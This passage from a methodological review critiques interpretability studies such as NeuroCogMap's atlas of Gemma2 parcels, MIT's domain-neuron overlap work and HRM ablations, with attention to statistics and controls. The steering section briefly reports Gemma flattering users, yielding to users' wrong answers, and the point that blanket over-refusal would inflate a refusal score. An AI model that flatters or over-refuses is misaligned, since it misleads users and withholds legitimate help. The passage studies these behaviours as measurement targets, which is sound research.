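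The atlas of Gemma2-2B has 270 parcels. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten up to 300 and chose the number with the best combined score. Clustering quality made up 40% of that score. The other 60% measured the quality and distinctness of the written descriptions, mostly as judged by a language model. The choice of 270 therefore depends largely on how well a language model can describe the parcels, and Gemma may have a different number of functional units.

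### Predicting activity from the descriptions

The best test of the labels is whether a parcel's description predicts when the parcel will be active. Sun and colleagues ran this test on 40 datasets they had kept out of the atlas. For each example, they gave a language model the ten parcel descriptions most similar to the example, and the model estimated how active each parcel would be. They compared these estimates with the real activity, then repeated the test with random clusters, a neuron-based version and a keywords-only version.

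The atlas predicted activity better than all three. The statistical test ranks the 40 differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour the atlas. The total would be 820 if the atlas did better on every dataset and about 410 if it made no difference. The actual totals ranged from 673 to 773, so the advantage is consistent, although these totals don't show how accurate the predictions were.

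This comes close to measuring interpretive value, using a language model in place of people. But a random cluster differs from a parcel in both its contents and its description, so the result can't separate the effect of the grouping from that of the description. Shuffling the descriptions among the 270 parcels would test the descriptions alone.

A second test is less informative because Sun and colleagues had grouped features that responded to the same sentences, which in itself tends to make a parcel's texts alike. The texts that most activated a parcel were more alike than texts from different parcels, with an average similarity of 0.638 against 0.433, and the reported test statistic is so high that this must hold for all 270 parcels. As with the lobules of the cerebellum, the comparison needs a baseline that shares the advantage created by the grouping.

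To see whether other models have similar parcels, they matched parcels across models by their descriptions. Matched parcels had similar functions far more often than random pairs did, but the matching had selected for similar functions. Activity is better evidence because the matching hadn't used it, and a parcel's activity predicted the activity of its match in another model much better than it predicted the activity of a random parcel. Different models evidently contain groups of features that respond to similar texts, and the descriptions are good enough to find them.

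### Changing the parcels

Researchers can steer a model by adding a parcel's features to its internal state or subtracting them. Sun and colleagues strengthened one parcel at a time and checked whether the model's answers moved closer to the parcel's description. They kept the best result from several strengths and left out answers that hadn't changed. This makes the test too easy to pass, because even if steering moved the text at random, the best of four independent attempts would move it towards the description 15 times out of 16. Sun and colleagues describe no comparison with another parcel's description, which would have shown how often answers move closer by chance.

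Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels, which served as a proper control. The t-values of 2.75 to 3.92, from 35 pairs, correspond to an average difference of about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. This moderate effect may be an overestimate, because the effects of steering had helped to determine the links.

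Sun and colleagues also tried to correct bad behaviour. They compared parcel activity in good and bad answers, then strengthened up to three parcels that were more active in good answers and suppressed up to three that were more active in bad ones.

| Model and behaviour | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, refuses harmful requests | 38.3% | 98.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, gives unbiased answers (four topics) | 58.3% | 84.5% |
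| Gemma2-9B, gives unbiased answers about disability | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, gives in to a user's wrong answer | 28.4% | 26.4% |

The first two gains are large, but a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100% in the first row. Sun and colleagues also compared steering with no steering, but not with steering random parcels. The names did not affect the result, because the procedure selects parcels by their activity.

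The results for detecting bad answers are similar. A score of 0.5 means a detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every bad answer above every good one. For biased answers from Gemma2-2B, the atlas scored 1.000 and a plain probe on the model's internal state scored 0.999. For hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), the atlas scored 0.681 on Gemma2-2B and 0.840 on Gemma2-9B, higher than the probe on both models. Dividing the model into parcels may therefore help detect hallucinations, but it barely improved the detection of bias.

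In one experiment, NeuroCogMap's written summaries seem to have been useful. An AI agent tried to improve a standard model of how people make choices in a two-stage game. One version of the agent was given only people's choices, and the other was also given NeuroCogMap's summaries of a language model simulating those people. The researchers scored the resulting models with the AIC, on which lower is better and each extra parameter adds two points. In the first group of new participants, the standard model scored 268.8, the model based on choices alone 268.7, and the model based on choices and summaries 262.5. In the second group, the scores were 478.3, 473.5 and 466.0. The summaries may have helped the agent find a better model, or one search may have been luckier. Repeating the searches with shuffled parcel names would help distinguish these explanations.

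### Does the hierarchy reflect prerequisites?

Sun and colleagues say that higher capabilities depend on lower ones, so their four levels are more than a descriptive grouping. They first show that the descriptions of parcels at each level resemble that level's definition more than the definitions of other levels. But they had already used similarity between descriptions to help link the parcels to capabilities, so this test is largely circular.

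The main evidence comes from models with 70 to 410 million parameters, trained from random weights on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Some exercises required one fact, either from text in the prompt (which stood for perception) or from memory (representation). Others required two facts in sequence (abstraction). Adding one-fact exercises improved accuracy on two-fact questions more than adding the same number of two-fact exercises. The difference was statistically significant at every model size, with five runs per condition.

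This is good evidence that small models learn to combine facts more easily if they also practise retrieving them one at a time. It is weak evidence about the atlas, because the experiment didn't involve Gemma or any of the parcels and left out the application level. The experiment also didn't test whether practice on two-fact questions helps with one-fact questions. If it helps just as much, neither skill is a prerequisite for the other, and the two support each other.

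The atlas would allow a more direct test. Researchers could suppress perception parcels in Gemma and measure the damage to abstraction tasks, then suppress abstraction parcels and measure the damage to perception tasks. If perception is a prerequisite for abstraction, the damage to abstraction tasks should be greater. Without such a result, the four levels are a sensible way to sort capabilities, but it isn't established that they depend on one another in that order.

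### Finding the neurons for a domain

For *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), four researchers at MIT collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a known network in the human brain. The researchers then asked whether tasks from the same domain depend on the same neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

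They built each task from pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table", for example, calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". Every neuron gets a score:

score = (activity on the first prompt − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its sensitivity is 0.5, it scores 1. If the answer doesn't depend on the neuron, its sensitivity is 0, so its score is 0 however strongly it responds to plurals. For each task, the researchers added up the scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

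The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number that appear in either set. The average was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For two sets of 1,000 neurons, that means about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Random sets would share only one or two, so tasks from different domains overlap far more than chance would produce, even though the researchers call their neurons "largely distinct".

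The researchers then patched the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task, replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on the other prompt of the pair. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the patched neurons | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
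| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The overall figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains count equally, the average is 19.1. That is still much more than the damage across domains, but the difference for social reasoning alone isn't statistically significant (p = 0.074).

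Some of this damage comes from the misleading activity that patching inserts. In one of the six models, patching formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the neurons to their average activity lowered it by only 8.0. Both methods did more damage within domains than across them, so the evidence that the neurons are specialised is stronger than the evidence that the models need them.

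### What a permutation test rules out

To test whether arbitrary labels would produce a similar difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap, the researchers shuffled the domain labels among the 46 tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time.

For example, suppose addition and code share 12% of their neurons, two grammar tasks share 14%, and each pair from different domains shares 3%. With the true labels, the average overlap is 13% within domains and 3% across them, a difference of 10 points. If we swap the labels of code and one grammar task, the within-domain average falls to 3% and the cross-domain average rises to 8%, a difference of −5 points. In the real data, none of the 10,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the true labels did.

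The comparison with scrambled labels shows that an arbitrary division of the tasks into groups of the same sizes would not usually do as well. A claim of interpretive value needs this comparison, but it doesn't show which property of the domains matters. For instance, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout with two worked examples, and tasks in one domain tend to share vocabulary. An effect of wording would also disappear when the labels were shuffled.

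The researchers also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap without using the labels, and the four groups matched the domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts scored at most 0.39. The domains still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similarity between prompts, though the effect was much smaller with the best measure of sentence meaning (0.14) than with cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). Wording probably explains only part of the pattern.

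A permutation test also compares the labels only with random ones, so another sensible division, perhaps with arithmetic, logic and code as separate domains, might still predict the overlap better.

### Null models for networks of parts

NeuroCogMap also maps the connections between parcels, and Sun and colleagues report that lower-level parcels have more connections. Neuroscientists have studied such networks for two decades. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, recommends their methods to AI researchers but warns that a graph measure means little unless it is compared with a null model, a random network that keeps the basic properties of the real one.

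One of its examples is the "rich club", a group of highly connected parts that are also well connected to each other. Suppose a network has 200 parts and 1,000 connections, so that about 5% of all pairs are connected. Two parts with 20 connections each would be connected by chance with a probability of about 20 × 20 / 2,000, or 20%. If 20% of the pairs of such hubs are connected, that is no more than chance predicts, even though it is four times the rate for all pairs. A test for a rich club should therefore compare the network with random networks in which every part keeps its number of connections.

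NeuroCogMap's connections need a null model for a different reason. Parcels with few features could seem well connected by chance, because Sun and colleagues counted only the strongest 10% of connections, and a connection's strength is an average over pairs of features, one from each parcel. Averages over fewer pairs vary more. If the values for single pairs vary randomly and independently around zero, an average over 4 pairs will typically be ten times as far from zero as an average over 400. Shuffling features among parcels, while keeping each parcel's size and mix of layers, would show whether lower-level parcels have more connections than expected by chance.

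### Stories built on names

The "Country Identification" parcel was more active in false answers than in true ones on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (a difference of 39.3). On NQ-Open, which asks plain factual questions, it was more active in true answers, by almost the same amount (39.7). Sun and colleagues interpret the first result as too much fact retrieval with too little checking, and the second as successful retrieval. Both interpretations are possible, but the names make it easy to explain a difference in either direction. The parcel may just respond to countries, which might come up more in the TruthfulQA questions that Gemma gets wrong and the NQ-Open questions that it gets right. Comparing true and false answers only on questions about countries would be a fairer test.

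A parcel's name can also draw attention to the wrong result. When Gemma flattered users while giving feedback on their work, Sun and colleagues found the activity of a parcel called "Self-Pride Recognition" to be "particularly informative", and suggested that the model had become more sensitive to the user's self-image. But that parcel's activity rose by only 2.6, compared with 12.7 for "Uncertainty Clarification Module" and 7.5 for "Mathematical Reasoning Core". Some of the work was mathematical, so the differences may partly reflect the kinds of work the model flattered users about.

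Sun and colleagues caution that a brain and a language model that share a task label don't necessarily share a computation. They give memory as an example. A person has to store information and recall it later, whereas a language model may still have the text in its context. The same caution applies to names like "verification" and "judgment", even without a comparison to brains.

The MIT study's domain names rest on better tests, but they too can suggest more than the evidence supports. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked many of their 46 tasks against human brain activity, so they are partly assuming that each task belongs to its brain network. In one social task, Ali has just won a competition and the model is asked how Ali feels. It might answer "joyful" by reasoning about Ali's mind or by associating winning with joy. The experiments show that such tasks share neurons,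 which is a reason to study those neurons together, but the label "social reasoning" is still a guess about what they do.

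## How to tell interpretive value from a hidden functional benefit

A hierarchy can improve a model's performance, help people understand the model, do both, or do neither, so researchers need to test for each effect separately.

### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Jolicoeur-Martineau reports one of ARC Prize's comparisons of HRM with a flat transformer as 39.0% against 35.7%. On 400 tasks, that is about 156 solved against 143. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

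√(0.39 × 0.61 / 400 + 0.357 × 0.643 / 400) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap of 3.3 points, so it runs from about −3 to +10. Zero is inside the interval, which makes the difference statistically non-significant. But a gain of 8 points is inside it too, and most engineers would be glad to have that.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that reporting a non-significant result as "no difference" is a widespread mistake. There may be no meaningful difference, or the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect one.

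An equivalence test can tell interpretive value from a hidden functional benefit. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference in performance that would matter to them. They then test the hypothesis that the true difference exceeds this margin in one direction, and the hypothesis that it does so in the other. If the data reject both at the 5% level, any remaining difference is probably too small to matter. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins gives the same answer.

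Suppose engineers had agreed that a gain of less than 3 points wouldn't justify HRM's second module. The result would be inconclusive, because the 90% interval, from −2.3 to +8.9, includes both no gain and gains well above 3 points.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance, because anyone who had already seen the interval could declare equivalence by choosing a margin of 9 points. Some fields have conventions for the margin. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug trials, where the 90% interval for the ratio between a new drug and the reference must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. AI researchers have no such rule, but they could consider how much work it takes to get the same gain another way. ARC Prize found that training HRM with 30 altered copies of each task came within 4% of its best performance, which took hundreds more copies. Someone who thinks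 the extra copies are worthwhile should also care about a gain of that size from a hierarchy.

Even if the two designs were exactly equal, researchers would need roughly 4,500 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points by this method. Sudoku-Extreme is much better suited because it has 423,000 test puzzles.

Some non-significant results do support equivalence. Rodrigues and Kang trained a new HRM and removed either its 50 most active autoencoder features or 50 random ones. On the same 200 Sudokus, accuracy fell by 1.59 points without the most active features and by 1.37 points without the random ones (p = 0.39). These figures imply a 90% interval of about −0.2 to +0.6 points for the extra loss from removing the most active features, so the two effects are equivalent within a margin of 1 point.

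### Pairing the tasks and repeating the training

The interval of −3 to +10 ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both models and others are too hard for both, so only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't can separate them. If HRM alone solves *b* tasks and the flat model alone solves *c*, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / 400) / 400

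The two percentages don't reveal how often the models disagreed. The table shows three possibilities, each with the same overall gap of 13 tasks.

| Tasks only HRM solves | Tasks only the flat model solves | 95% interval for HRM's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | −3.4 to +9.9 points |
| 38 | 25 | −0.6 to +7.1 points |
| 23 | 10 | +0.5 to +6.0 points |

The first row applies if success on a task with one model is unrelated to success with the other, so pairing does not help. In the last row, the same 13 tasks are enough to show that HRM was better. ARC Prize could calculate the real interval from its records of which tasks each model solved.

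Even a paired interval applies only to two particular trained models, so a claim about the two designs must also allow for variation between training runs. If each design's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval in the middle row widens to about −3.5 to +10 with one run of each. With five runs of each, it narrows to about −1.4 to +7.9. The actual spread may be larger, since TRM's two Sudoku runs ended almost 15 points apart.

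### Where a benefit can hide

An equivalence test covers only the quantity that researchers measured. Two models with equal final scores may still differ in the ways listed below.

| Possible benefit | Comparison that could reveal it | Evidence on HRM's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Less computation | Accuracy after equal training time | Unfavourable: the flat model of Ge and colleagues trained in less than half the time |
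| Sample efficiency | Accuracy after training on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 puzzles | Missing: ARC Prize and Rodrigues and Kang did not vary the amount of data in their comparisons with flat models |
| Training stability | Spread between runs, and scores at the end of training as well as at the best point | Incomplete: Rodrigues and Kang's flat model got much worse after its best point, but they did not follow HRM's training |
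| New tasks | Accuracy on kinds of puzzle absent from training | Missing, and hard to get on ARC-AGI, where HRM can only attempt tasks whose codes it has learned |
| Larger scale | The gap between designs at several model sizes | Missing: the main comparisons used models of about 27 million parameters |

Sample efficiency and stability seem the most promising places to look, because a slow state may help by discouraging memorisation.

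Testing for many possible benefits also increases the risk of a false positive. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" benefit when none exists. Researchers should therefore name the benefit they expect before testing, or require stronger evidence from each test.

### Why ablation overstates what a part contributes

Ablating part of a trained network often reduces performance much more than training the network without that part. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured both effects in networks that label positions along a genome by ancestry. The parts were blocks that let the network combine information from distant positions.

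| Data | Accuracy lost when Tian removed the blocks after training | Accuracy lost when Tian trained without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated genomes | 35.1 points | 4.2 points | 8.3 |
| Real genomes | 29.2 points | 1.8 points | 16.1 |

The blocks also contained normalisation layers, which rescale the network's activity using averages over the whole sequence. These averages carry information from distant positions. A network that trains without the blocks learns to get that information from its other normalisation layers, but an already trained network can't suddenly do so. When Tian changed the normalisation to use each position separately, ablation hurt performance only about 1.2 times as much as training without the blocks did. How much ablation exaggerates a part's importance therefore depends on what else researchers remove with it.

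Ablation can also exaggerate how much a network's dependence on long-range blocks grows with task difficulty. In a version of the experiment that removed fewer blocks, Tian measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy survived. As the task became harder, the surviving share fell from 79% to 28% after ablation, but only from 97% to 90% after training without the blocks. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that hard tasks depend heavily on long-range blocks, although a network can learn those tasks almost as well without them.

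Similarly, zeroing z_H in a trained HRM badly damages it, but Ge and colleagues' model learned Sudoku about as well without a high-level module.

Retraining can repair some of this damage, depending on how much of the network can change. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes an image classifier that lost up to 30 points of accuracy after ablation. One more pass through the training data brought it back to within a point of its original level. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026), researchers disabled a cerebellum-like module in a recurrent network and retrained only the output layer. On one task, accuracy stayed close to chance. The output layer couldn't compensate for the missing module, but a network trained without the module from the start might have learned another solution.

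Animals can also recover from the loss of a part. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The sudden change disturbs other circuits that would otherwise adapt. They also note that later parts of a language model can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, so ablation can understate what the head normally does.

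Better ablation methods can reduce the extra damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) recommends estimating the best performance the model could have achieved without information from the part. If two methods remove all of that information and one does more damage, the difference can't be due to the missing information. But even the best ablation can't show whether the part was necessary for training.

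### Measuring what the labels add

To measure interpretive value, researchers first need predictions to score. Hu and colleagues advise them to state what operation a part performs and derive predictions from it, such as when an intervention should have an effect and which quantities it should leave alone. The share of correct predictions can then serve as a score:

interpretive value = accuracy with the real labels − accuracy with control labels

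The predictions must concern interventions that nobody used to write the labels, since a description written to fit known results will fit them.

One possible control shuffles the names and descriptions of the parts but leaves the parts themselves unchanged. This tests whether the labels assign the right functions to the parts. Another control divides the system into arbitrary parts of equal size to test whether the original boundaries were well placed.

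Suppose a model's state has eight blocks, and its designers call blocks 1–4 the "store" and blocks 5–8 the "scratchpad". A researcher ablates blocks 1, 2, 5 and 6 one at a time, and accuracy falls by 20, 16, 2 and 4 points. The researcher then predicts whether ablating each of the other blocks will lower accuracy by more than 8 points, using the average drop for the tested blocks in its group. As a control, the researcher makes the same predictions with odd-numbered blocks in one group and even-numbered blocks in the other.

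| Block | Actual loss | Prediction with the real groups | Prediction with odd and even groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 18 (correct) | 11 (correct) |
| 4 | 14 | 18 (correct) | 10 (correct) |
| 7 | 1 | 3 (correct) | 11 (wrong) |
| 8 | 3 | 3 (correct) | 10 (wrong) |

The real groups give the right answer for all four blocks and the arbitrary groups for two, a gain of 50 percentage points. One arbitrary division might be unusually good or bad, so the researcher should try many. There are 18 ways to form two groups that each contain two tested and two untested blocks. Their average accuracy is 50%, and only the real division scores 100%. Even this perfect result has a p-value of 1/18, or about 0.056, so a convincing test needs more than eight blocks.

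A permutation test also needs enough labels to rearrange. HRM has only two, which allow just two arrangements, so a permutation test on a single HRM could never be convincing. Researchers would have to combine results from many models or tasks. BMAM's five modules allow 120 arrangements, and NeuroCogMap's 270 parcels allow more than anyone could try. The MIT study of language models permuted its domain labels to explain which tasks share neurons, but it did not test whether the labels help people predict anything.

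The control group should also see the model's wiring. Anyone who knows that only z_H feeds HRM's output can predict that replacing z_H just before the output will change the answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the name "high-level" helped. A functional label may even lower people's scores, as labels based on HRM's Sudoku results probably would on mazes.

### A robot that explains itself

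*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a hierarchy makes a system easier for people to understand. The system decides what a robot should do in a group conversation. The flat version chooses directly among ten behaviours, such as asking the whole group a question. The hierarchical version decides in stages, such as whether to start a topic or respond, what kind of remark to make, and whether to address one person or everyone.

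The hierarchy had no significant effect on accuracy. On the largest dataset, the best flat version chose the right behaviour 64.0% of the time and the best hierarchical version 63.2%. Nigro and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy doesn't compromise performance. But the variation between their ten test sets implies a 90% interval of roughly −6 to +4 percentage points for the hierarchy's effect, so they haven't shown that the two versions' accuracies are within 3 points of each other.

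In the study of explanations, 20 people watched clips of the robot. The researchers had built simple decision trees to imitate each version's choices, and a language model turned the relevant paths through the trees into sentences.

| Measure | Hierarchical explanations | Flat explanations | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction score | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Times chosen in a direct comparison, out of 80 | 45 | 23 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
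| Accuracy in predicting the robot's behaviour | Similar | Similar | No |

In the other 12 comparisons, participants found both explanations acceptable (7) or neither (5). Nigro and colleagues also report that people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful, but the difference was not significant, so the evidence for a preference comes from the direct comparisons.

The prediction task comes closest to testing interpretive value. Each clip stopped just before the robot spoke. Participants read an explanation with the robot's decision hidden, then guessed what kind of remark the robot would make and to whom. Neither type of explanation helped them guess better than they did without one. However, each participant saw only two clips with each type, which gave 40 guesses per type in total. If about half the guesses were right, the study could easily have missed a real difference of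 20 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether people preferred the hierarchy itself. The language model received a path for every stage of the hierarchical decision but only one path for the flat decision, so participants may have liked getting more reasons. A fair control would be an equally deep hierarchy with arbitrary groups, such as one that grouped questions to individuals with answers to the whole group. If people still preferred the original hierarchy, its categories would explain the preference.

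### A chip with known parts

Researchers don't know the correct description of a trained network in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know what every part of that chip does.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a simulation in which each of a chip's 3,510 transistors was disabled in turn to see whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a game happens to need. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would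 fit the results for these three games but probably fail on a fourth, so labels have to be tested on unseen cases.

Observing the chip was misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting it. Knowing the true boundaries of the chip's functional parts didn't solve the problem either. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity within those parts and used a standard statistical method to infer which parts influenced which, they found some real connections but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

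Researchers could use the chip to calibrate a measure of interpretive value. They could disable half the transistors, use the engineers' map to predict the effects of disabling the rest, and compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of predictions from arbitrary maps. The engineers' map should be more accurate. If it isn't, whether the game starts might be too crude an outcome to reveal what the parts do, and a low score for HRM's labels on a similarly crude outcome would mean little.

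*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, objects that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design transistors, logic and games separately, so that each layer works whatever the details of the others, and there is little reason for one transistor to correspond to anything in a game. Learning, by contrast, gradually adjusts the parts of a brain or neural network to improve the behaviour of the whole, so a part is more likely to correspond to something recognisable.

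This is a good reason to expect neuroscience methods to work better on HRM than on the chip. But trained networks can mislead researchers too, as Rodrigues and Kang's probes showed.

### When labels help researchers build something better

A label can also improve performance indirectly, by giving a researcher an idea for a better design. This benefits the new system without changing how the labelled one works. HRM may be an example, since its designers took the idea of two speeds from neuroscience.

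The argument for TRM's most important change, tracing errors through a whole round of updates, didn't depend on the new names, even though TRM looks like another case of names leading to an improvement. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's shortcut assumes settled states, but the states were still changing in the plot that HRM's designers published, even though the plot used many more updates than their experiments. That objection would be just as strong if the states were called "planner" and "worker".

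Labels can also slow research down. Jolicoeur-Martineau complains that HRM's biological explanation made it very hard to work out why the model was designed the way it was, and that the designers had published no ablation table.

An experiment could measure the indirect benefit. Several teams would get the same model and the same budget for improving it. Some would also get the real labels, some scrambled ones and some neutral names such as "state 1", and the researchers would compare the resulting systems on new tasks. AI agents could act as the teams, which would make it practical to repeat the experiment many times. The search for a better model of human choices, run with and without NeuroCogMap's summaries, was a small step in this direction.

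### Four possible outcomes

The table places each AI case according to the best evidence so far. "Only" means that researchers have not shown the other effect, but have not ruled it out either. The exceptions are NeuroCogMap and the domain labels, where the other effect is ruled out because they came after training.

| Outcome | Case | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional benefit and interpretive value | AIR on Sudoku, when its two states receive different inputs | Predictions of unseen interventions, with real and scrambled labels |
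| Functional benefit and interpretive value | Audiovisual networks with brain-like wiring | More random wirings, harder sounds and a prediction test |
| Functional benefit only | Slow states in TRM and STRM | Interventions on the slow and fast parts, compared with random groups |
| Functional benefit only | Han's two-speed language model | A flat model that trains properly and has the same gates |
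| Interpretive value only | HRM | An equivalence test with paired tasks and repeated runs, and the same interventions on arbitrary halves of a flat model |
| Interpretive value only | HiBRIDGE | Better predictions as well as a preference, and a comparison with an arbitrary hierarchy |
| Interpretive value only | NeuroCogMap | Predictions with shuffled descriptions |
| Interpretive value only | Domain labels in the MIT study | Comparisons with other sensible domains, and predictions made by people |
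| Neither | BMAM | A version with a single store, and a prediction test with scrambled module names |
| Neither | ZenBrain | A test in which all seven layers work, and an equivalence test against the flat store |
| Neither | Jeong's miniature brain | A recall task that the network can learn, and a control with two unnamed banks |
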